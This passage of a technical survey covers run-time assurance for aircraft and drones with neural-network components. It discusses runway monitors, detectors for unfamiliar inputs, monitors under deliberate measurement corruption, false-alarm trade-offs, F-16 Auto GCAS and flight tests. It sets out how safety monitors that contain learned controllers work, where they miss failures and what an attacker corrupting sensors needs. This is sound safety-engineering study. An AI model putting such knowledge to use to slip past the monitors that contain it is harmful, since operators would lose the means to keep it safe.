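The network that Cofer's team deliberately trained on morning images was part of a larger demonstration of such cross-checks. Collins Aerospace ran the project with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, using Boeing's Deep Taxi autonomy platform. The aircraft steers by the network's estimate of the centreline's position. The assured parts must keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

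They do this with several monitors, three of which estimate the distance from the centreline by conventional methods.

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity that GPS measures | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also resets the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available; starts from the best earlier estimate |
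| Network confidence | Tests whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after the aircraft has slowed or stopped |

The ranking makes sense because errors build up at different rates. An error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity puts the estimated position off by 3 metres after a minute. An error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts it off by 0.5 metres after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore cover a short gap but not a whole trip down the runway. A monitor selector continually chooses the source with the highest confidence.

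A second assured part, the contingency manager, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. It chooses based on the aircraft's predicted distance from the centreline, including the distance at which it would come to rest if it braked. An aircraft moving at 10 m/s, pointing 3 degrees away from the runway's direction and braking at 2 m/s², needs 25 metres to stop and moves about 1.3 metres sideways. At 5 m/s, it needs only 6.25 metres and moves about 0.3 metres sideways. Slowing down leaves room for another metre of uncertainty and gives time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise. Without the slow command, the aircraft would more often have to stop on the runway.

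The assurance argument has a branch for each of these choices. The claim in one branch is that the monitors are diverse and that the system selects among them properly. In another, the claim is that the monitor selector and the contingency manager are correct because software tools generated both from formal specifications, with a proof. Another branch covers the commands and the aim of avoiding unnecessary stops. The team also modelled the architecture in a formal language and verified that each part's guarantees match the assumptions of the parts that depend on it. According to Cofer, the team used AGREE for this verification and Resolute for the assurance case.

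The proofs cover the logic that acts on the measurements, but not the accuracy of the estimated uncertainties that the selector depends on. If the GPS monitor reported an error of 1 metre when the true error was 10, even a correct selector would choose the wrong source. The diversity claim is also weaker if the computer-vision monitor uses the same camera as the network, because a dirty lens could then disable both through a common cause.

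Cofer shows the morning-trained network running in the afternoon, first without containment, when it behaves unsafely, and then with monitors that keep the aircraft safe. In another run, a network trained only on afternoon images controlled the aircraft at noon, and the monitors again slowed or stopped it in time. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstrations show that this kind of containment can work but not how reliably.

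Cofer also asks whether designers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. On a runway they seem able to, because the painted line and the satellites provide other ways to find the position. Applying the same scheme to the parked truck would first require another sensor that detects trucks.

### Mapping where the network works

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) measures how a network for the same task performs under different conditions. The aircraft taxied down a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator, and a simple controller steered it using the network's estimates of its distance from the centreline and its heading error. The study used SYSAI to analyse the system before operation and R2U2 to monitor it in operation.

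SYSAI chooses the starting conditions for a simulated run, records the result and updates a statistical model of where the system fails. It then concentrates further runs near the estimated boundary between success and failure. This saves a lot of time, because every run happens in real time and takes about three minutes.

A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. At 9 a.m. in clear conditions, almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40 feet (12.2 metres), and all stayed within 50 feet. Aircraft that started left of the centreline did much better than those that started right of it.

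With the 40-foot limit, He and colleagues found the success rate satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., and it dropped sharply outside those hours. Earlier images were too dark, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* reports that the network was trained only on images from 9 a.m., and that its performance was best around noon and dropped after 2 p.m.

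They used this to derive a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The rule is easy to certify because it needs only a reliable clock. But time is only a proxy for light, and the rule would allow operation during a thunderstorm at noon, so He and Schumann add separate limits on the image's brightness and fuzziness, which conventional code can measure. The time limit seems generous because it allows half an hour of operation after the decline begins.

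R2U2 can also check how long a condition lasts, which prevents a single bad reading from causing a takeover. For example, He and colleagues raise an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for more than ten seconds. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course at their speed limit of 5 m/s moves about 8.7 metres sideways in that time, more than two-thirds of the 40-foot allowance. A builder would have to choose a shorter time for an aircraft already near the edge.

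Another set of rules deals with dirt on the camera lens. SYSAI showed that spots in many parts of the image did no harm, but those near the horizon or close to the front wheel could make the system fail. The monitor therefore locates an obstruction with a conventional algorithm and compares its position with a map of the dangerous regions. A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would cause many false activations.

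He and Schumann had two networks. The first performed better overall, but the second was less sensitive to dirt, so R2U2 switches to the second when a spot appears where the first is weak. It uses a certified fallback only if neither network meets the requirements. An example rule in a shorter version of their work allows a switch between networks only if the image has been too fuzzy for at least ten seconds, the time is after 11 a.m., and the second network has not been active in the past 20 seconds.

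He and Schumann regard R2U2's result as assurance that the chosen network will perform safely. This seems too strong. The switching code may be correct, but the map of good and bad conditions comes from a sample of simulated runs that varied only the conditions SYSAI was told to vary.

Many of the rules also use the network's own estimates. One requires an alarm when the aircraft is near the right edge and keeps pointing further right. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, this alarm doesn't sound. He and Schumann acknowledge that the monitor has no access to the true position, and they add a navigation source such as GPS but don't treat it as verified. Their results describe the networks' performance and the rules derived from that performance, but don't compare success rates with and without the monitor, so the evidence that R2U2 helps is weaker than the evidence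 that it is needed.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

When no second measurement exists, designers can at least check whether the network is operating in conditions like those it was trained on. Cofer's confidence monitor does this. One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on morning images will usually reconstruct morning scenes well but do worse on a runway with long afternoon shadows. The difference between the original and the reconstructed image serves as a score for how unfamiliar the image is.

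The designer still has to decide which score is too high. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combines autoencoders and similar models with conformal anomaly detection, and lists airport images, self-driving data and an underwater vehicle among the test cases. A conformal detector compares the new score with the scores of *n* familiar images that the designer has kept out of training. If *k* of them score at least as high as the new image, then

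*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

Suppose only four of 999 familiar images score at least as high as the new one. Then *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the designer has set the limit at 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm.

This method guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most 1% if the new image comes from the same conditions as the familiar ones. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch an unfamiliar image, because that depends on what the image contains. A detector that reliably detects fog may miss a freshly painted line in the wrong place. The designer can measure the detection rate for fog, snow and every other condition in the test set, but not for a condition that nobody thought to include.

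The detector also flags unfamiliar images whether or not the estimate is wrong. It gives a false alarm if the network finds the centreline correctly in an unfamiliar scene, and no alarm if the network gives a wrong estimate in a familiar one.

Statistical claims about the network have a similar weakness. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's generalisation error as

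*G* = Σ 1[*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] × *O*(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*.

*N*(*x*) is the network's output and *f*(*x*) is the correct output. The bracketed term is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree, and *O*(*x*) is the probability of encountering input *x* in operation. For a classifier, *G* is the probability of failure on demand used in safety standards.

The result depends on *O*, which the network's developers don't control. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of night images and 0.01% of day images. If one image in 100 is taken at night, it fails about once in 5,000 images. If the operator starts flying at night half the time, the same network fails about once in 200 images, so the original claim about its reliability is wrong by a factor of 25.

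Even a detector that catches 99% of unfamiliar scenes can fall far short of what a high criticality level requires. Suppose that, without the detector, such scenes would make the aircraft leave the runway once every 100 hours. With it, the aircraft would still leave the runway once every 10,000 hours. If leaving the runway is catastrophic, this is 100,000 times the rate allowed for an airliner. Checking more images of the same scene may not help much, because a strange shadow stays in view, and a detector that misses it in one image will probably miss it in the next hundred.

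The builder also cannot easily use Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which multiplies the controller's failure probability by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Bensalem and colleagues consider it unlikely that a perfect learned model exists for any real application, since failures are so easy to find. An autoencoder is a learned model, so the probability that it is imperfect is close to 1, and the bound is barely lower than the controller's failure probability alone.

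A detector for unfamiliar inputs can still be useful if the central safety claim doesn't depend on it. In Cofer's design, it helps decide when an aircraft that has slowed or stopped may return to normal operation. If it wrongly accepts an image, the GPS, computer-vision and inertial monitors can stop the aircraft again. With only the detector, a builder could reasonably claim fewer accidents but would not have a level A monitor.

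### How much the monitor must be able to observe

The monitors described so far deal with accidental errors. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks what a monitor needs if someone can deliberately corrupt some of its measurements. The preprint concerns learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where many measurements come from customers' handsets. Al-Eryani argues that existing guarantees for run-time assurance assume the monitor's measurements are either perfect or subject to random errors at a known rate. Deliberate errors have no such rate, so a probability calculation can't account for them.

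The main condition is that correct measurements outnumber corrupt ones. Two correct altimeters can outvote a false third, but if there are only two altimeters, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong without showing which. In general, tolerating *q* corrupt altimeters requires at least 2*q* + 1 altimeters in total.

Al-Eryani proves a more general version for systems that change over time and whose sensors measure different things. If up to *q* measurement channels may be corrupt, then after any 2*q* channels are removed, the rest must still determine the quantity on which safety depends. Without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the monitor to keep the system safe while interrupting the controller only when it should.

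If the condition fails, a safe course of events and an unsafe one can produce the same measurements. Any monitor that uses only those measurements must either interrupt the safe one or allow the unsafe one. This is true even when the measurements are noisy, and a better algorithm or a faster computer can't change it. Encryption and authentication don't solve the problem either, because they can establish where a measurement came from but not whether it is true.

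The condition requires the monitor to have only enough information about the state to tell whether the system is on the safe side of the limit. On Al-Eryani's example network, not requiring the complete state raised the number of corrupt channels that the monitor could tolerate from one to two or three, depending on how the safety limit was defined. Designers can also protect particular channels so that the monitor can trust them. If the trusted channels determine the state by themselves, every other channel may be corrupt at once. In the example, three trusted counters raised the number of corrupt channels that the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

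These figures apply only to that example. An error of less than one per cent in the system model could change the calculated number of tolerable channels threefold, so Al-Eryani recommends always stating the safety margin used in the calculation.

The condition also applies to a perception network that nobody has attacked. Under the worst-case assumption, an uncertified network can output any value at any time, so the builder must treat its estimate as a corrupt channel. Copies of the network, such as the three perception units in Paul and colleagues' runway system, don't count as separate votes if one unfamiliar scene can mislead them all. A monitor with no other measurement then cannot determine the aircraft's position.

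On the runway, the trusted sensors don't have to be as accurate as the network. A GPS position that may be wrong by 3 metres is too coarse to keep the nose wheel on the centreline, but it is accurate enough to distinguish an offset of 2 metres from one of 12. The network can steer precisely while the monitor uses GPS to keep the aircraft from leaving the runway.

When the measurements are consistent with several positions, Al-Eryani recommends a monitor that considers all of them instead of picking the most likely. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 12 metres of the line. If the trusted measurements place it 5 to 9 metres away, the network can keep control because every possible position is safe. If they place it 9 to 13 metres away, the monitor must slow or stop the aircraft, even though it may be only 9 metres from the line.

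## The costs of containment in simulation and flight

A monitor works correctly when it stops a taxiing aircraft that might be too far from the centreline, even if the aircraft was within its limit. In that case, however, the stop blocks a runway unnecessarily. A builder has to add up such disruptions before deciding whether a contained learning controller is worth having.

Containment can reduce performance near the limits. Hobbs and colleagues mention measuring this loss by the size of the difference between the controller's command and the command the vehicle received, or by the total of that difference over time. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking simulations, one over-cautious filter cut the success rate from 80% to 3%.

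With a switch, the loss is easier to picture as lost space. Suppose a drone may fly in a box 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 50 metres high, and the monitor takes over whenever the drone comes within 10 metres of any side. That leaves the drone a box of 80 by 80 by 30 metres, or 38% of the original volume.

F3269-21 forbids operation outside the coverage, so all the performance an advanced controller could offer there is lost. Hook and colleagues report that earlier research allowed only one recovery region, that of a single conventionally certified controller. This made a performance gain from the advanced controller difficult to justify, because it could operate only where the conventional one could recover the system.

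### Missed and false activations

A monitor can fail to act when it should, or act when it doesn't need to. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by moving the trigger threshold, but this increases the other.

Suppose a monitor protects an aircraft from hitting the ground. It estimates how much clearance an immediate pull-up would leave, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres. On a dangerous approach, the true clearance has fallen to zero at the last moment when a pull-up would work. On a deliberate low pass, it never falls below 30 metres. If the monitor makes one measurement at the critical moment of each approach, the error rates are:

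| Pull up if the estimate is below | Dangerous approaches missed | Safe passes interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 15 m | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 m | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 30 m | 0.1% | 50% |

The nuisance is greater than it appears from the percentages, because safe passes are much more common than dangerous ones. With 1,000 safe passes for every dangerous approach, the 20-metre threshold interrupts 159 safe passes for each crash it could prevent.

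Only better information reduces both errors at once. If the designer halves the measurement error to 5 metres, a 15-metre threshold misses about 0.1% of dangerous approaches and interrupts about 0.1% of safe passes.

### A switching policy learned by reinforcement learning

A monitor can also get better information by using more of the measurements it already has. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a simulated six-rotor drone. An ordinary path-following autopilot, standing in for an off-the-shelf product, had to fly the drone through four waypoints inside a box-shaped geofence, with a different random wind on each flight. Without protection, the drone left the box in about a quarter of the flights.

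The recovery was to turn off the rotors and open a parachute. This can't be undone, so a false activation costs the whole mission.

The engineered policy opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance δ of the edge. The learned policy used nine quantities: the distance to the edge in three directions, the drone's speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute was already open. It scored each of its two options with a weighted sum of these quantities and chose the option with the higher score. Lazarus and colleagues avoided a deep neural network for the switch because it has to be easy to verify.

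Training set the weights by giving the policy a penalty of 1 for leaving the box and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. At the last chance to open it, continuing has an expected penalty of *p*, the probability that the drone will leave. If the parachute is sure to keep the drone inside, opening it is therefore better when

*p* > α.

With α = 0.2, the drone should continue if the risk is 10% and open the parachute if it is 30%. A larger α gives fewer false activations and more missed ones.

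The training nearly failed because reinforcement learning has to try actions at random to discover what they do. If a flight has 1,000 steps and the policy picks one of its two options at random in 1% of them, the chance of finishing without accidentally opening the parachute is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In the first experiments, the parachute opened on every flight, so the policy never learned the value of completing a mission. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first fitting the weights to flights made with the engineered policy, then continuing training from there.

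Lazarus and colleagues tested both policies with the same random winds and recorded how often the parachute opened and how often the drone stayed inside the box. They repeated this for different values of δ and α to produce a curve for each policy. The learned policy was consistently better, but the improvement is hard to quantify because they present the curves without stating the underlying rates.

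The engineered policy was also a weak baseline, because it treated a drone flying away from the fence the same as one flying straight at it. A rule based on stopping distance, like the one for the car and the wall, would have been a fairer comparison. Much of the improvement may come from using speed and wind, not from learning. The parachute model was also simple. Its drag slowed only the fall, but a real parachute drifts with the wind and might carry the drone over the fence. The experiment covered one route and did not prove that the learned policy acts in time, so a builder who needed a level A switch would still have to find that evidence.

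### Repeated takeovers in a jet engine

An engine's existing conventional controller can serve as the backup. Conventional controllers can't measure thrust, so they regulate something related to it, such as fan speed or the ratio of pressures across the engine. They also have to leave enough margin against a compressor stall for a worn-out engine, which is more than a new one needs. In *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, Wong, Schierman and colleagues simulated an advanced controller that estimates thrust and stall margin directly and retunes itself as the engine ages. Whenever the conventional controller takes over, the engine loses the benefit of those direct estimates.

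The monitor checked limits on quantities such as rotor speed, pressure and estimated stall margin. It returned control to the advanced controller once every quantity had stayed within its limits for one second. To test it, the researchers made the fan-speed sensor read 500 revolutions per minute too low in cruise and then raised the power. The monitor took over about 16 or 17 seconds into the run, returned control at about 18 seconds, and took over again a second later. The switching continued for most of the run, and the fan speed rose and fell with it.

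The conventional controller satisfied the limits, but the sensor was still faulty when the advanced controller resumed. Wong and colleagues largely fixed this by also comparing the advanced controller's estimates with the engine's measured outputs, which detected the fault itself rather than only its effects. The conventional controller took over whenever any estimate differed from the measured output by more than 1%, and the monitor returned control only twice during the run.

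The study also found false alarms. In one take-off run, the monitor took over twice before the researchers had introduced any fault. Even after a takeover, some quantities eventually exceeded their limits because the momentum of the fan and compressors kept them changing. A wider margin would help, but it would restrict the advanced controller more, and Wong and colleagues left the right size as an open question. The study was preliminary and used a self-tuning estimator rather than a neural network.

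### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, in which the untrusted component is the pilot, has the best operational record. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it rescued a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. As the instructor made the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

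According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system finds its position by GPS and scans a digital map of the terrain around the aircraft's present and projected path. It starts the recovery "at the last instant". The pilot doesn't have to act but can override it, according to Defence Blog.

This late timing makes sense for fighter pilots, who often fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that interrupted safe low passes would disrupt their training, and pilots who expected false activations might override a necessary one. AFRL says that a related system, which also prevents collisions between aircraft, manoeuvres at the last instant so that pilots are free to practise close-in combat. Castrejon mentions a low-level F-35C test flight through West Virginia in June 2019, which checked that Auto GCAS gave no false warnings when the aircraft flew as low as pilots would in service.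 The late timing may also explain why some F-16 pilots thought they had flown the recovery themselves.

Delaying a recovery reduces the margin for error. If the map understates the height of a ridge, a recovery planned for the last instant has little room to spare.

#### The count of aircraft and pilots saved

The US Air Force fielded Auto GCAS on the F-16 in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. By May 2020, the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved nine aircraft and 10 pilots, according to Defence Blog. AFRL raised the count to 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a rescue that July. In June 2023, the count was 12 aircraft and 13 lives, according to Castrejon. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the system as expanding and being upgraded but gives no newer total.

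AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The 12 rescues alone can't establish that rate. Even with no failures, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 22% with 95% confidence. Confirming a 98% success rate at the same confidence would take about 150 rescues without a failure, so the claim has to rest on testing and analysis. The share of aircraft lost this way is also uncertain. AFRL attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions, while Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, gives 26% of aircraft losses, perhaps because the two figures cover different aircraft or years.

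The count also omits false activations, so nobody can place Auto GCAS on a curve like the one Lazarus and colleagues drew for the drone.

#### What a trusted backup costs

Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft by rolling level and pulling up, a manoeuvre every pilot learns. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes research spanning nearly three decades, with flight tests on an F-16D from 2009. Much of that effort presumably went into deciding when to act, since the manoeuvre itself is simple.

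Mid-air collisions show the losses that a gap in coverage can allow. The related system, Auto ICAS, prevents both ground and mid-air collisions, and AFRL demonstrated it successfully in flight tests in 2017. But its monitor needs to know where other aircraft are, and when AFRL described the system, there was no suitable encrypted data link to provide their positions. AFRL reports that the Air Force had lost an average of one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions. The US defence department projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone.

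#### How far the record applies to learned controllers

Auto GCAS shows that a monitor can rescue an aircraft without a model of the pilot or software flying it. The monitor only had to detect that the student pilot's aircraft was about to hit the ground. The same recovery would presumably have worked if a neural network had put the aircraft into that dive.

Auto GCAS protects the F-16 against only one hazard, hitting the ground. The aircraft may still fly without protection against mid-air collisions because the Air Force trusts its pilots to avoid other aircraft most of the time. That trust does not extend to an uncertified network, so under F3269-21 its builder would need a monitor and a backup for every serious hazard the network could cause, including stalls, mid-air collisions and flying into forbidden airspace.

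Pilots also rarely need rescuing. The system made about a dozen rescues in almost nine years across a fleet of hundreds of aircraft. A poorly trained network might need as many in a week, and in stranger situations. The record is therefore little evidence of how the system would perform with such a network.

Replacing the pilot with a network would also require removing the pilot's override, which lets the untrusted component overrule the monitor. The override is reasonable when that component is a trained officer who can see that the map is wrong, but giving it to a network would defeat the purpose of containment.

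### Flight tests of untrusted software

Engineers have also flown untrusted software behind monitors, though usually with a human ready to take over.

Hook and colleagues ran preliminary tests on small drones, with a human pilot as the backup, and found that they needed detailed recordings of the monitor's behaviour to understand what the system had done. Certification was still a future step.

#### NASA's urban drone flights

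NASA's Langley Research Center ran a much larger campaign with an eight-rotor drone and a commercial autopilot. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues report 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022 in which the monitoring system only recorded what it would have done. In 54 further flights, up to October 2023, it could command the autopilot.

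Separate monitors looked for different dangers, and each danger had a fixed response:

| Danger | Trigger | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure-level satellite count or position uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost link to the pilot | Weak radio signal | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
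| Nearby obstacle | Less than 50 feet away | Hover | 3 |

Another function estimated the harm the drone would do if it fell, using its speed, the wind and the number of people below. Depending on the result, the function recommended an assigned landing or an immediate one. If several dangers arose at once, the system chose the most urgent response.

The buildings and crowds existed only in software, and the test range was empty. The researchers designed the routes to encounter dangers, so the number of interventions doesn't measure how often a real city flight would need one. In one of the two flights that Ancel and colleagues describe in detail, the system intervened four times: twice to hover, once to start an assigned landing and once to land immediately. In the other, it responded to six dangers, and the autopilot reacted by itself to a seventh, a weak telemetry signal. After each manoeuvre,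 the pilot took back control and flew the drone past the danger.

One of these interventions shows how a takeover can create a new hazard. The drone was in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings, above a dense virtual crowd. The obstacle monitor recommended hovering, but the other recommendation had priority, so the drone began to descend. A controlled descent is presumably better than a fall, but on a real street it would still have brought eight spinning rotors down onto the crowd.

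The system also lacked one of the parts that F3269-21 requires. Its responses were the commercial autopilot's own landing, return and hover modes, so it relied on the untrusted component to carry them out. If the autopilot had lost control of the drone, a command to land would have been useless. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full system would have an independent, highly assured controller for this case. They used formal methods to develop the part that checked whether the autopilot could carry out a command, and they call their geofence monitor highly assured, but the system they describe was built for research and was not certified. The pilot could disconnect it from the autopilot with a switch, which served as a backup for the monitor.

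#### Learned agents on the X-62A and the F-16

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests new autonomy software on a Learjet and an experimental fighter called the X-62A VISTA. According to Hobbs, as reported by Castrejon, engineers define a "sandbox" with tighter limits than the aircraft's own, such as a lower maximum speed. If the software leaves the sandbox, a monitor gives control to a human pilot. Hobbs hoped to add a geofence to keep the aircraft inside a mapped area.

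The shrinking gives the pilot time to react, so it serves the same purpose as the gap between the trigger threshold and the safety bounds. It also limits the tests to part of what the aircraft can do, and a combat aircraft might need all of it.

In February 2026, Lockheed's Skunk Works acknowledged an experiment in which test pilots used AI aboard the X-62A to evade a simulated missile, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026). The notice does not report how often a pilot or the monitor intervened, so the experiment is evidence that the software can perform the manoeuvre but provides little evidence about containment.

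A newer programme, VENOM, separates the autonomy software from the software that keeps the aircraft flying. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) describes six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base with autonomy software on top of unchanged core avionics. A pilot commands the take-off, can override the software, and can use a single switch to move control between pilot and software. Leaving the flight-critical parts unchanged keeps certification short. The programme is intended to collect flight-test data on a large scale.

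Unchanged avionics would carry out a well-formed command to fly towards a mountain, so something else has to reject unsafe commands from the autonomy software. In VENOM, the pilot can do that. An uncrewed combat aircraft with the same division between autonomy software and avionics would need a certified monitor and backup controller to do the work that these tests have left to people.

| Test | What was contained | What contained it | Interventions | Were the assured parts certified? |
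|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Terrain monitor and automatic recovery | 12 aircraft saved by June 2023 | In operational military service |
| Small drone, Hook and colleagues | Autopilot with bad position data | Position monitor and human pilot | Several per flight | No |
| Urban drone, Ancel and colleagues | Commercial autopilot | Several monitors, using the autopilot's own modes | Four and six in two flights | No, research system |
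| X-62A and Learjet | New autonomy software | Envelope monitor and human pilot | No count in Castrejon's account | Backup is a human pilot |

### The objection that containment excuses poor components

Run-time assurance may encourage manufacturers to fly bad software. If the safety case holds whatever the learning component does, they have less reason to spend money on improving the component.

Mark Mote, quoted by Castrejon, says that engineers can wrap any potentially unsafe system in something that guarantees safety and "have to know nothing" about the algorithm inside. The article he wrote with Hobbs and colleagues presents run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the controller. Both statements can be right, because the proof of safety doesn't need to refer to the controller, but a system that relies on that proof every few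 minutes is still a bad one to fly.

F3269-21 also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for "poor complex function design or implementation". The warning is aimed at builders who know that a component is bad and expect the monitor to make up for it. An unproven component is not necessarily poor, and an automotive part without aviation paperwork may be excellent.

The autopilot of the drone with the parachute left the geofence in about a quarter of flights. Even a perfect switch, with no false activations, would therefore have ended about a quarter of the missions under a parachute, limiting the completion rate to about 75%. With that recovery method, only a better autopilot, or one that coped better with wind, could have raised the rate further.

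Frequent takeovers also add risk. If one parachute landing in 10,000 injures somebody, a drone that opens its parachute on a quarter of its flights would injure somebody about once in 40,000 flights. With an autopilot good enough to need the parachute only once in 10,000 flights, the drone would injure somebody about once in 100 million flights.

ASTM's warning is only a recommendation, because the standard words it as something designers "should" do. The recommended limit on false alarms doesn't stop a bad component from flying either. An alarm isn't false when the danger is real, so a component could need the monitor to rescue the aircraft on every flight without exceeding the limit. To close this gap, a builder or regulator could also limit total takeovers per flight hour and ground any version of the component that exceeds that limit.
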